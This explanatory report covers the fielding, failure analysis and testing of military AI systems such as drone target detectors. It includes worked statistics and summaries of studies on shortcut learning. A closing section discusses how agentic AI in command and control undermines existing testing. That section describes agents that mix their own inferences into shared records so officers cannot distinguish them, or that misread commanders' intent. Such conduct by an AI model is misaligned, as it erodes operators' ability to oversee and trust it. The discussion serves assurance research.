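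On the last day, the Army announced that the command network was ready to spread to more units. Ellis called it "functional but not optimized" in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). The Army had other evidence from earlier events, since two divisions had been trying versions of the network since September 2025. But its evaluators had not finished with the largest and hardest trial, and almost two weeks after the announcement the Army's test command told DefenseScoop that it was still working on the results.

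### The Carnegie study of barriers

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) examines why such systems take so long to become useful. Jake Steckler is a former Army aviation officer, and the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published his paper in August. He used autonomous drones as his case study and interviewed people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, industry and universities. He sorted the barriers into eight categories, which he acknowledges often overlap, and considered which ones a major war would remove.

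| Barrier | One of Steckler's examples | Effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object detectors that fit on small onboard computers do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | More money and talent would help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army kept pairing Apache helicopters with Shadow drones until 2025, after units had begun leaving the drones at home | Resistance would fade after a slow start |
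| Bureaucratic processes | The Replicator program promised thousands of drones by August 2025 and delivered hundreds | Approvals would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an older drone | These would be among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | One manufacturer said that building drones in the United States cost 100 times as much, because of limits on Chinese parts | Shortages of key parts would persist |
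| Testing requirements | The MQ-8C uncrewed helicopter flew within about a year of its contract but needed six more years to enter service | Testing would shorten, with some minimum standard left |
| Integration | A warship's captain put off an AI software update during fighting with the Houthis | Much of the difficulty would remain |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan waited up to an hour for permission to fire | Some delay would remain |

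Steckler's best-documented case is the Shadow drone, partly because he served in a squadron that flew it. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that Apache crews could handle. The crews were already busy, and the drone's controls did not fit easily into their cockpit. Better AI would not have fixed the slow launch or the weather limits. Steckler writes that the Army named his squadron its top aviation battalion in 2021 partly for its commitment to pairing Shadows with Apaches, and was still publishing praise for the idea in 2024, months after announcing its end. He blames a culture that rewards reports of success and gives junior leaders few ways to report that a system does not work.

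The study explains well how a failure can continue for years after a system's users know about it. It cannot show how common each barrier is, because Steckler chose his examples to illustrate the categories. Some examples also fit more than one category. Steckler attributes the captain's decision to delay the update to missing doctrine and training, but another reader could call it a failure of testing, and the captain may have had good reason to be cautious.

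Steckler wants the Pentagon to keep some barriers. He thinks field trials by ordinary users may be enough for cheap drones with narrow jobs, but he wants closer testing of complex ones. He also criticizes the 2025 cuts to the Pentagon's test office.

### Ukrainian units and the radio link

Ukraine has used far more drones in combat than the United States, and most of these drones still need a pilot. The main technical threat is electronic warfare, which can jam satellite navigation and cut the radio link through which the pilot sees and steers. Some units avoid the radio by flying drones that trail a fiber-optic cable.

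Another answer is autonomous terminal guidance, which keeps the drone flying toward a target the pilot has selected if the link fails. Steckler reports that one Ukrainian firm sells guidance modules for $300, and cites a 2025 CSIS estimate that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need to launch about seven drones for one to arrive without the assistance, and fewer than two with it. Strike precision remained low, so drones that reached their targets may not have destroyed them.

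Here AI makes up for a weakness in the hardware, but the model can also fail, and once the link is gone the pilot cannot correct a drone that has locked onto the wrong vehicle. Ukraine has kept people closely involved. It trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, which makes the $300 modules, called swarming, in which drones coordinate with each other, "overstated".

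American drones that had done well enough at home often struggled in Ukraine. The Switchblade, a small attack drone, had not been tested against jamming as heavy as Russia's, and it underperformed. RazomUA reported that Ukraine's security service stopped using Anduril's Altius drone in 2024 because it often lost communications and missed its targets. Anduril says Altius hit many Russian targets but admits that Altius and Ghost, another of its drones, struggled early in the war. It used feedback from Ukrainian units to redesign Ghost as Ghost X.

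Ukraine has cut the time for testing and approving an uncrewed system from one or two years to as little as two weeks. It also discards bad equipment quickly. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes bad, "we simply stop using it." This works for cheap drones that a unit can replace the same week, but it would be a poor way to test a large autonomous aircraft. Units that drop a drone without recording why may also leave the next buyer to discover the same fault.

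### Telling a model failure from the rest

A drone may miss a truck because of dust on the lens, an overheated processor, a model that misclassified the truck as a rock, a late steering command, or a dead motor. Someone watching from a hill would see the same miss in each case.

If the drone recorded its data, an engineer can check each step in order, starting with the video. If a person cannot find the truck in the video either, the model had little chance. If the truck is clear, the engineer runs the same video through the same version of the model on a laboratory computer. A wrong answer there suggests a fault in the model. If the model is right in the laboratory but was wrong in the air, the evidence suggests a problem with the onboard computer, which may have skipped frames because it was hot. If the model found the truck in flight but the drone turned elsewhere, the engineer compares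 the commands one program sent with those the next one received and carried out. A command that disappeared or changed on the way is an integration failure, and one that reached a motor but produced no movement is probably a hardware failure.

When records are poor, trying different combinations of software and boats helps locate a fault. If a program stalls one company's boats but runs well on another's, and the first company's boats run well with different software, the fault is probably in the connection between the program and those boats.

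Some failures have more than one cause. A small drone cannot power a large computer, so its designers choose a smaller, less accurate model. When that model mistakes a truck for a rock, the model has failed, but a better battery might have prevented the error.

People also have reasons to prefer one explanation of a failure over another. During Project Convergence the Army kept company staff out of the training area so that soldiers would fight without their help. When a soldier complained of a 30-second delay in using a Rogue 1 drone, its maker, Teledyne, called the report "suspect" and said its staff had had very little time to train the operators. The company may have been right. For the systems they focused on, the Army's evaluators checked soldiers' complaints against digital logs from the equipment, but a drone that burns, sinks or disappears behind a ridge may leave no log.

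Demonstrations hide these differences because the organizers can make conditions easy for every part of a mission except the model. In a hypothetical mission, the model and five other parts must all work, and the model works 90% of the time everywhere. On a calm day with fresh batteries and a clear radio link, the other five each work 99% of the time, and the mission succeeds in 0.9 × 0.99⁵, or about 86% of attempts. In the field, the other five each work 90% of the time, and success falls to 0.9⁶, or about 53%. A spectator at both events might conclude that the AI had failed in the field, even though the model worked equally well in both.

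Organizers can also make the model's task easy. *Drone Test*, a skeptical article in the newsletter Spoils of War, mocks a film of an Altius drone hitting a black cross on white desert, a target that very simple software could find. At Fort Irwin, soldiers showed a DefenseScoop reporter a two-minute drone flight, too short to reveal much about overheating or battery life.

Longer demonstrations can still leave out important information. In October 2026, Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai announced that a 368-ton vessel had sailed autonomously near Long Beach for about three and a half hours. The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy* reports that the trial included responses to system failures, which many demonstrations do not attempt. But the account comes from the companies and does not state which failures they staged or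 whether the vessel handled all of them on the first try. A buyer would learn more by choosing the faults, such as a dead radio or a false position signal, without telling the company, and by counting every mission the crew canceled or restarted.

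## How investigators trace an unexpected failure to its cause

Suppose an army unit's drones search for trucks, and the detector finds 89% of them by day but only 66% at dusk. The unit's officers conclude that the model performs poorly in dim light and ask the developer to retrain it on darker images. They have made a common mistake by overlooking other differences between the flights. By day the drones look steeply down on open ground, but at dusk they watch for ambushes and look across scrub at a shallow angle. Light, angle and background all change together, so any of them could explain the misses. Investigators have several methods for separating such causes, but some would wrongly support the officers' conclusion.

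### Rebuilding the timeline

Most inquiries start from one event. Investigators collect video, software logs, radio recordings and interviews, correct for differences between clocks, and build a timeline with a source for each entry. The timeline is most useful where a machine's record contradicts what people remember.

The crew of the USS Vincennes reported that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending while their Aegis system recorded it climbing. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding recounts a later reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway that may explain the discrepancy. Aegis labels each aircraft with a track number, and it may have automatically switched the airliner to a number that another American ship had entered. When the crew asked about the old number, it already belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. The crew may instead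 have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as falling altitude. The order of events fits either explanation, so it does not show which is correct.

For one truck that the drone missed, the list might show that it left the trees at 18:42, the camera passed over it without an alert at 18:43, and a patrol came across it at 18:55. The camera logs light levels automatically, but nobody records the vegetation around the truck. Investigators who rely on the log will find low light in case after case, and the officers' theory will look stronger each time.

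### Listing what could go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military has used since the 1940s, starts from the parts of a system. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and the effect of each failure. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and how hard it is to notice, then multiply the three scores to rank what to fix. For example, a detector that misses trucks in low light might score 8, 5 and 9, which gives 360, while a dropped radio link might score 8, 2 and 3, which gives 48. The list contains only failures that somebody thought of, so the real cause of an unexpected failure might not be on it.

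The list is harder to write for learned components. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) suggests examining each exchange between person and machine. Analysts ask how often the output is acceptable, whether the errors follow a pattern, and whether the same input always gives the same output. They also ask how much small changes in the input matter, how the system reports uncertainty, and whether it degrades gradually outside its design conditions. Then they trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In the paper's invented example, an AI tool gives air traffic controllers a landing order that they cannot understand in time. One controller may stop using the tool while another follows it blindly, so a single fault can lead to opposite errors. For the truck detector, asking about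 patterns would at least prompt engineers to look for one.

The US services have applied such analysis to AI before fielding it. At the Naval Postgraduate School, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues looked for failure modes in decision aids for air and missile defense (*Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, 2021). Their work was part of a wider study that separated root causes that arise in development, such as a model fitted too closely to its training examples, from those that arise in use, such as a cyberattack.

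A fault tree works backward from one bad outcome. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the method in the 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Analysts ask what could produce the outcome directly, then what could produce each of those events, and join them with "or" and "and". If any of several independent faults is enough, the chance of the outcome is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…,

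and if all of them must happen, it is p₁ × p₂ and so on. Suppose a truck reaches cover only if the drone misses it, which happens 34% of the time at dusk, and a ground observer misses it too, which happens 30% of the time. The tree gives about 10%. But scrub may hide the truck from both, and then the true figure could be as high as 30%.

### Unsafe instructions between working parts

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control without assuming that something broke. According to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), the method suits accidents that come from unsafe interactions between parts that each work correctly.

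Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent, such as an ambushed convoy. They diagram who controls what, including the instructions each controller sends and the feedback it receives. For each instruction, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong moment, or stop it too early. Then they work out why a controller might make each of these mistakes and write a requirement to prevent it.

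In the truck example, an officer tells a convoy that the road is clear because the screen shows no alerts. The camera, detector and radio all work as designed, but the officer believes that no alert means no truck. One remedy is for the screen to mark ground as unsearched if the drone has viewed it only in conditions where the detector often fails. That would protect the convoy even if nobody learned why the model misses trucks, but someone would still have to find out which conditions cause it to miss them.

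Defense organizations have used Leveson's approach for years. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025) cites a 2006 safety assessment of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System and a study of a Royal Navy missile-simulation exercise with Hawk jets. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that the method takes a lot of expert labor. *RL-STPA* (2026) adds that the method's steps map clearly onto engineered components but need reinterpreting when the controller is a trained network.

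### Splitting the results by condition

Analysts can test the officers' theory with records the unit already has. They watch the video again, count every truck, and group the results by camera angle as well as time of day.

| | Steep view | Shallow view | All trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 828 of 900 (92%) | 61 of 100 (61%) | 889 of 1,000 (89%) |
| Dusk | 182 of 200 (91%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 662 of 1,000 (66%) |

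At the same viewing angle, the detector performs almost as well at dusk as by day. The 23-point gap arises because most dusk flights used the shallow angle, at which the detector performs badly at any hour. Adding darker training images would have cost money and done almost nothing to close the gap.

The table includes only 100 trucks that the drones saw at a shallow angle by day. The difference between 61% and 60% therefore has a margin of error of about ten points, so dim light might still do some harm. Splitting the data more finely makes this problem worse. Four times of day, three angles, five backgrounds and four kinds of weather give 240 combinations, with about eight trucks in each, so some groups will look alarming by chance.

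Splitting the records also can't separate the effects of conditions that always changed together. If every shallow view was across scrub and every steep view was of open ground, the records can't show whether the angle or the scrub caused the failure.

### Changing one thing at a time

To separate angle from background, the unit can park its own trucks and fly over them. The usual approach is to start from a standard condition and change one factor while holding the rest fixed. In this example the crew tries every combination, with these detection rates:

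| | Open ground | Scrub |
|---|---|---|
| Steep view | 92% | 87% |
| Shallow view | 89% | 60% |

If the crew had started from the steep view of open ground and changed one factor at a time, it would have found that a shallow angle lowers performance by 3 points and scrub lowers it by 5. Together, these losses would give 84% for a shallow view across scrub, but the real figure is 60%. Neither factor does much harm without the other. Testing every combination would have revealed this with any number of factors, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Eight factors with two settings each need 256 tests, compared with nine when changing one factor at a time.

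In *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2026), Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, most of them at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, measured how misleading isolated tests can be. They tested a standard image classifier on pictures with impulse noise, which scatters wrong pixels across the image. The noise lowered accuracy by 29 points on otherwise clean images. On images that also had other distortions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points in one simulated setting and 12 in another. Here the isolated test made the danger look too large, whereas in the truck example isolated tests make it look too small.

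### Removing the truck from the picture

An analyst reviewing the missed trucks notices that none has visible wheel tracks. Scrub hides tracks from a low camera, but they are visible between the bushes from above and from any angle on open ground. The model may have learned to look for tracks as well as trucks. To check, the team edits the pictures of open ground taken from a steep angle. When they paint out the tracks, detection falls from 92% to 60%. When they paint out the truck and leave only the tracks, the detector still reports a truck 40% of the time.

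The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, turns such results into shares. It averages what each element adds over every order in which someone could add them. If the detector reports nothing when neither element is present, the tracks contribute

½ × 40 + ½ × (92 − 60) = 36 points,

and the truck contributes the other 56.

Real detectors behave this way. MSTAR, a 1990s collection of radar images of ten military vehicles, is the standard test for recognizing vehicles by radar. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) blanked out either the vehicle or everything around it in images from MSTAR and from ATRNet-STAR, a newer collection covering 40 civilian vehicles.

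| Images | Whole image | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Shaya trained a new network for each kind of image, so the 73.3% shows how much the background reveals about the vehicle, not how much a network trained on whole images relies on it. The new scenes are better evidence of that reliance. The network did worse there with the whole image than with the vehicle alone, which means the background was misleading it. A model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did not fix the problem. It was 4 to 6 points better than the ordinary network at identifying vehicles from images that didn't show them.

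Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology studied networks trained on whole images in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They calculated Shapley values for the vehicle, its shadow and the surrounding ground in eight models on MSTAR. The ground accounted for 27% to 50% of the total, and the model with the highest share was right on 98% of test images. One reason the models used the ground was that the contrast between each vehicle and its surroundings was similar in the training and test images. When the researchers varied this contrast at random, the models used the ground less, but the larger ones still recognized the ground's texture.

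A shortage of images from one angle may also produce a failure that appears to have a different cause. Networks that Shaya trained at one viewing angle were right 22% of the time when tested at another 45 degrees away. Adding images at the test angle for 30 of the 40 vehicles cut accuracy on the other ten to 9%. The networks misidentified nine in ten pictures of those ten as vehicles they had seen at that angle. Fixing the truck detector by adding shallow-angle pictures of trucks alone might therefore cause it to label tanks as trucks.

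### Estimating causes from records

Controlled flights are impossible if the trucks belong to the enemy or the failure happened months ago. Causal analysis tries to get the same answer from ordinary records, with the help of a diagram of what influences what. In the example, the type of mission determines both the hour and the angle. A fair comparison therefore gives day and dusk the same mix of angles:

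P(found | do(dusk)) = Σ P(found | dusk, angle) × P(angle).

The "do" means that the unit sets the time to dusk and changes nothing else. Drones viewed 55% of all the trucks from a steep angle, so the result for dusk is 0.55 × 91% + 0.45 × 60%, or 77%. The same calculation for day gives 78%. Whether this adjustment is right depends on the diagram. If darkness made crews fly at a shallow angle, the angle would be part of how dusk causes misses, and adjusting for it would hide a real effect.

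The Software Engineering Institute, a defense-funded center at Carnegie Mellon University, has built a free tool called AI Robustness (AIR) on this principle. *Using end-to-end Causal Inference to Assess AI/ML Classifier Health* (Testa, 2024) demonstrates AIR on a unit that flies drones from two bases and wants to predict which missions will capture the images they were sent for. The unit's best classifier suggested that the choice of base hardly mattered.

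The user gives AIR the training data, the classifier, and a file that ranks the variables by what can affect what (temperature can cause ice, but not the reverse). The tool first infers a causal diagram. Then it finds two sets of variables to adjust for, estimates a range for the effect of the base with each, and compares the classifier's figure with both ranges. In the demonstration, the classifier's figure fell outside both. AIR identified the region's sensitivity and the mission's urgency as the data to check before retraining.

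It is reassuring when the two estimates agree, but both rely on the same diagram and the same records. If nobody logged the wheel tracks, AIR could not adjust for them. Testa called the tool a work in progress, and in 2025 Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI Tool Helps Federal Agencies Detect AI Bias and Build Trust* still invited Defense Department partners to try it.

Drenkow and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated images for which they knew the true effects. They used simulated images because public collections rarely include the camera settings and other details the method needs. The method's estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, and removing or adding up to four arrows in the diagram increased the average error by less than half a point. The researchers did not test diagrams that lacked a whole factor.

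### Heat maps and what they miss

Many developers would start with an explanation tool, which colors the pixels in an image that seem to have influenced the model's output most. A common method calculates how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly.

In 2017, DARPA began a four-year program on explainable AI. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, it aimed to develop models that are easier to explain, find better ways to present explanations, and understand the psychology of explanation. One group of experiments compared four combinations of explanations and found that none was clearly best. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, another team's account of its work, reports that explanations must be closely tailored to the situation, and that many reinforcement learning agents with high scores were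 extremely brittle and hard to explain.

Later work raises doubts about whether the maps show what a model learned. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures carried a watermark. Those networks used the watermark, and their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer went with dogs. Five popular explanation methods correctly highlighted the watermark for these networks, but they also highlighted it for networks trained on images where it appeared equally often on cats and dogs, and for networks that had never seen it. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-finding filter. A bright patch on the wheel tracks would therefore be weak evidence that the truck detector relies on them.

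The maps also can't show the cause of a missed target when that cause is something absent from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to recognize sheep by a patch added to the training pictures, and then labeled sheep as cows when the patch was missing. A map of one of those pictures could not highlight the missing patch, just as a map of a truck in the scrub could not highlight the missing tracks that made the detector fail. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that users may also judge a map to be bad when it correctly reveals a shortcut.

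Saliency maps are more useful for suggesting possible causes than for confirming them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes a technique that sorts the maps of many images into groups. An unusual group can suggest a cause, which analysts can then test by editing images or flying again.

### Causes that predate the accident

All these methods examine an existing system. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that software accidents often stem from how the military bought the software years earlier.

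Ding contrasts this argument with two established theories. According to normal accident theory, some disasters are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next with little time to step in. High reliability theory, by contrast, holds that organizations can run dangerous technology safely if they defer to experienced operators and learn from mistakes. Ding objects that scholars using either theory start their analysis once the software is in service, when crews can't change much. The Pentagon has traditionally bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors write requirements, then design, build and test in sequence, so users try the software only near the end.

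Ding looks beyond the crew of the Vincennes to RCA, the radio company that built Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems, argued for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without it, sailors had to compare readings taken at different times and do the arithmetic in combat. Jaffe recalled that the Navy discussed the requirements document with the company in a single meeting of a few hours. The official inquiry into the shootdown mentions the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

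Ding also studies the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and notes that operational tests had already revealed the danger of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. His clearest case is an earlier Patriot failure in 1991, when an Iraqi Scud killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The failure came from a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long without restarting it.

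In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. Normal accident theory would emphasize the crowded strait and complicated steering software, but the crew was also exhausted and poorly trained, which fits high reliability theory. Ding adds that the Navy had not consulted its own experts on designing equipment for people, and that sailors had been switching off the touch screens to avoid changing course by accident. The Navy dismissed the ship's top officers. In Ding's fourth case, a success, the Air Force's own software unit, Kessel Run, fixed an overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, because its engineers were used to working with the tool's users.

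The argument is strong on what official inquiries leave out, and Ding tested it on accidents that other scholars had used to illustrate rival theories. The case that the waterfall process made accidents more likely is weaker. Most military software of the period was developed with that process, including programs that never killed anyone, so finding it behind three accidents does not show that it raised the risk. Comparing accident rates across development methods would be better evidence. Ding also accepts that the false missile track in the loss of the Navy F/A-18 fits normal accident theory, and that Kessel Run's success covers only one mission.

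In the truck example, his approach would lead investigators to the contract. If it specified 90% accuracy and didn't mention terrain, the developer had no reason to photograph trucks in scrub. Soldiers who had hunted vehicles there could have warned of the gap before training began. Frequent software updates would give those soldiers more chances to point out such gaps, but they also make failures harder to trace. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms that armed forces buy over decades and software that must change within days or hours. An investigator who arrives a month after a failure may find that the model responsible has been replaced, and can examine it only if someone kept a copy.

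### Whether a learned system has a cause that people can state

The truck detector's failures have a tentative explanation that a sergeant can use. The detector relies on wheel tracks, and scrub hides them from a low camera. If that is right, the detector should also miss more trucks on paved roads and raise false alerts on empty dirt tracks. If new flights confirm this, the explanation will be about as solid as most accident findings. A theory that fits only the original failures, as the dim light theory did, has not passed that test.

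Investigators usually cannot tell which of a model's parameters caused a failure. Researchers are trying to do so with methods that break a network's internal signals into separate features. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds these methods promising for detecting simple false clues, but they often reveal nothing on data unlike the training data. The paper also attributes models' reliance on false clues to training, which rewards the use of any clue that lowers average error.

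If investigators can't find an explanation, they can retrain the model several times on the same data from different random starting points. A failure that appears in every copy probably comes from the data or the method, while one that appears in a single copy is an accident of that training run, and the developer can discard that copy. Investigators can also map the conditions in which the failure recurs and restrict use there, even without knowing the cause. For radar, Shaya proposes measuring the gap between an image's angle and the nearest training angle for each vehicle, and sending the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The rule is easy to apply because radar operators always know the angle, but it would not help with wheel tracks, which nobody logs.

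## How systems are tested before and after they are fielded

Suppose the developer retrains the truck detector so that it no longer relies on wheel tracks, and the army unit flies it over 16 trucks parked in scrub. If it finds all 16, the unit can claim with 80% confidence that the detector finds at least 90% of trucks in those conditions. Most officers would expect a perfect score to justify a stronger claim, and even this one no longer holds if the conditions change or the developer retrains the model again.

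### How many trials are enough

Testers work out the number of trials by asking how easily a bad system could pass. If a system succeeds in a share R of trials, the chance that it succeeds n times in a row is Rⁿ. Testers set R at the lowest reliability they would accept, then make n large enough that a system at that level would pass with a probability of at most 1 − C, where C is the confidence they want. Solving Rⁿ = 1 − C gives

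n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

which they round up. For 90% reliability at 80% confidence, the answer is 16 trials without a failure. For 99% at 95% confidence it is 299, and for a weapon that may fail only once in 10,000 uses it is nearly 30,000.

The confidence figure describes the test, not the probability that the system is good, though people often misread it that way. A system that works 99% of the time or less would get through 299 trials without a failure at most one time in 20. If a program office tests 20 such systems, or one system 20 times with trivial changes, the chance of at least one flawless result can be as high as 64%. Anyone judging a flawless result should therefore ask how many tests came before it.

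The rule can also fail good systems. A system that works 99.5% of the time has half the permitted failure rate, but it would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time. Testers can allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim. They have to choose between these tests beforehand, because extending the test only after a failure gives a poor system a second chance to pass.

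The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they sample all the conditions of use, and both assumptions can easily fail. A developer who counts 299 video frames from ten flights may have only ten independent trials, because neighboring frames tend to succeed or fail together. Ten flawless trials show only 74% reliability at 95% confidence. A detector that finds every truck in clear weather but only 60% of trucks in fog would pass any number of clear-weather trials, but it would find 92% of trucks overall if a fifth of them were in fog.

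Retraining causes a different problem, because the earlier trials tested a model that the unit no longer uses. Those trials may still be a rough guide, but the new model has no trials of its own yet.

### Choosing the conditions

Testers can learn much more from 300 trucks if they choose the test conditions well. In a designed experiment, they plan the combinations of conditions in advance so that each trial gives information about several factors at once. For eight factors with two settings each, a standard design needs only 16 of the 256 combinations. Each setting appears in half of those 16, paired equally often with both settings of every other factor.

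With 20 trucks in each of the 16 conditions, every comparison uses all 320 trucks, 160 at each of a factor's two settings. If the detector finds about 80% of them, the margin of error for each factor's effect is about 9 points. Starting from one standard condition and changing a single factor at a time would spread the same trucks over nine conditions, about 36 in each, and raise the margin of error to about 19 points.

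Eight factors form 28 pairs. With only 16 conditions, these pairs fall into seven groups of four, and the unit can't separate the effects of pairs in the same group. The combination of a shallow view and scrub, which made the truck detector fail although neither factor did much harm alone, would show up as a strong effect in one group. The unit would then need extra flights to learn which of the four pairs was responsible.

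Software testers often use even smaller designs. Six tests are enough to include every pair of settings among eight such factors at least once. This works well for finding a fault that appears whenever two settings are combined, such as a crash that occurs with one particular map format and radio. It doesn't work for a fault that raises the share of missed trucks from 10% to 40%, because a single test of each pair can't measure a rate.

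Because learned models can be brittle, testers also need to search for failures between the planned test conditions. CNAS (2025) recommended that the Pentagon adapt its test safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life. That could make it easier to fly a drone in conditions where it will probably crash, and developers may learn more from that crash than from another success in good weather. CNAS also advised testers to keep revising their measures, because a system with a good technical score may not succeed on a mission.

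### What the manuals and advisers ask for

Before operational testing, contractors and the government do developmental testing to improve a design. In live-fire testing, government testers measure how well a weapon destroys its target and how well a system survives being hit. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on December 9, 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. A separate guidebook from February 2025 covers developmental testing.

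According to a briefing on testing policy from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, manuals set out what programs must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) notes that test guidance is generally optional. A program manager who is short of time can therefore skip much of the detailed advice on testing a model during development, when faults are cheapest to fix.

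Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) that technology readiness levels, the Pentagon's usual measure of maturity, also miss what goes wrong with AI. The levels run from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operation. A prototype that works in an operational environment reaches level 7, but an AI model at that level may still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey would add five criteria: whether the system pursues its commanders' goals, whether test evidence justifies trusting it, who oversees it, whether its data suit the mission, and whether its users are ready.

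The list would catch omissions, such as a well-tested detector whose operators have had no training, but it would not show how much evidence is enough. Browne and Bailey accept that deciding how closely a system must match its commanders' goals is partly a matter of judgment, and that AI may need thousands of test cases where a physical system needs few.

Advisory panels have concentrated on organization. In 2023, the National Academies asked the Air Force to appoint a champion for AI testing. In an August 2024 report on testing ordered by Congress, the Defense Science Board called for a strategic shift in how the Pentagon acquires weapons, according to GAO. In May, a related task force of the board had recommended that the Pentagon invest in digital engineering and in people who can use it for testing. These are plausible remedies for slow, late testing, but neither panel could show how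 many failures they would prevent.

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued a directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI, including reliability, throughout a system's life and requires the main defence organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for following them. In the United States, by contrast, Representative Don Bacon, a Republican, complained at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often has "too little clarity in who is responsible for what", Military Times (2026) reported.

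### Why AI agents strain these methods

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that will continuously search intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing". An agent here is a model with a memory, access to tools such as databases and sensors, and a control loop that lets it take many steps toward a goal.

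Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods can support such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions about the system under test that underlie these practices, and concluded that agents weaken all eight.

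One assumption, which the formula for failure-free trials also needs, is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. This may not hold for an agent's steps, because the output of each step becomes the input to the next. If each of 20 steps goes right 99% of the time regardless of the others, all 20 go right about 82% of the time. If an early mistake makes later ones more likely, testers can't calculate the result from single steps. They have to run the whole task many times and report how much the results vary. Richard and colleagues describe two staffs that give the same planning problem to the same agent and get different plans, although neither staff has made an error.

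Another assumption is that test results stay valid until somebody changes the system. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the ships around a naval task group from one watch to the next. It stores its own inferences along with the sensor reports, and the officer who takes over can't tell them apart. The stored information affects the agent's later behavior, but the software version stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Even 299 flawless runs with an empty memory would not be evidence of how the agent behaves once it has stored information.

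Testers also lose some control over the inputs because the agent decides which sensors to query. If it queries different ones in fog, a comparison of foggy and clear days mixes the effect of the weather with the effect of the agent's choices. Grouping similar cases and testing one from each group becomes unreliable too. For example, if a tester groups all unit reassignments together and samples only the move of a maintenance unit between rear areas, the test will miss the danger of moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack starts.

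It can be hard to decide what counts as a failure. An agent may reorder a headquarters' priorities because new intelligence has arrived or because it has misread the commander's intent, and the output can be identical in both cases. To tell these cases apart, testers need a record of the steps that led to the output.

Richard and colleagues describe an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. They consider the argument the weak part, because the agent in the field may differ from the agent in the test. They recommend narrower claims rather than concluding that agents are untestable. "This agent is reliable" is too broad, but a tester might be able to support the claim that an agent cannot reassign units outside a named area because separate software blocks the order. They also want evidence to expire under stated conditions and the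 remaining uncertainty to have a named owner, so that the decision to field an agent can be reconsidered after it enters service.

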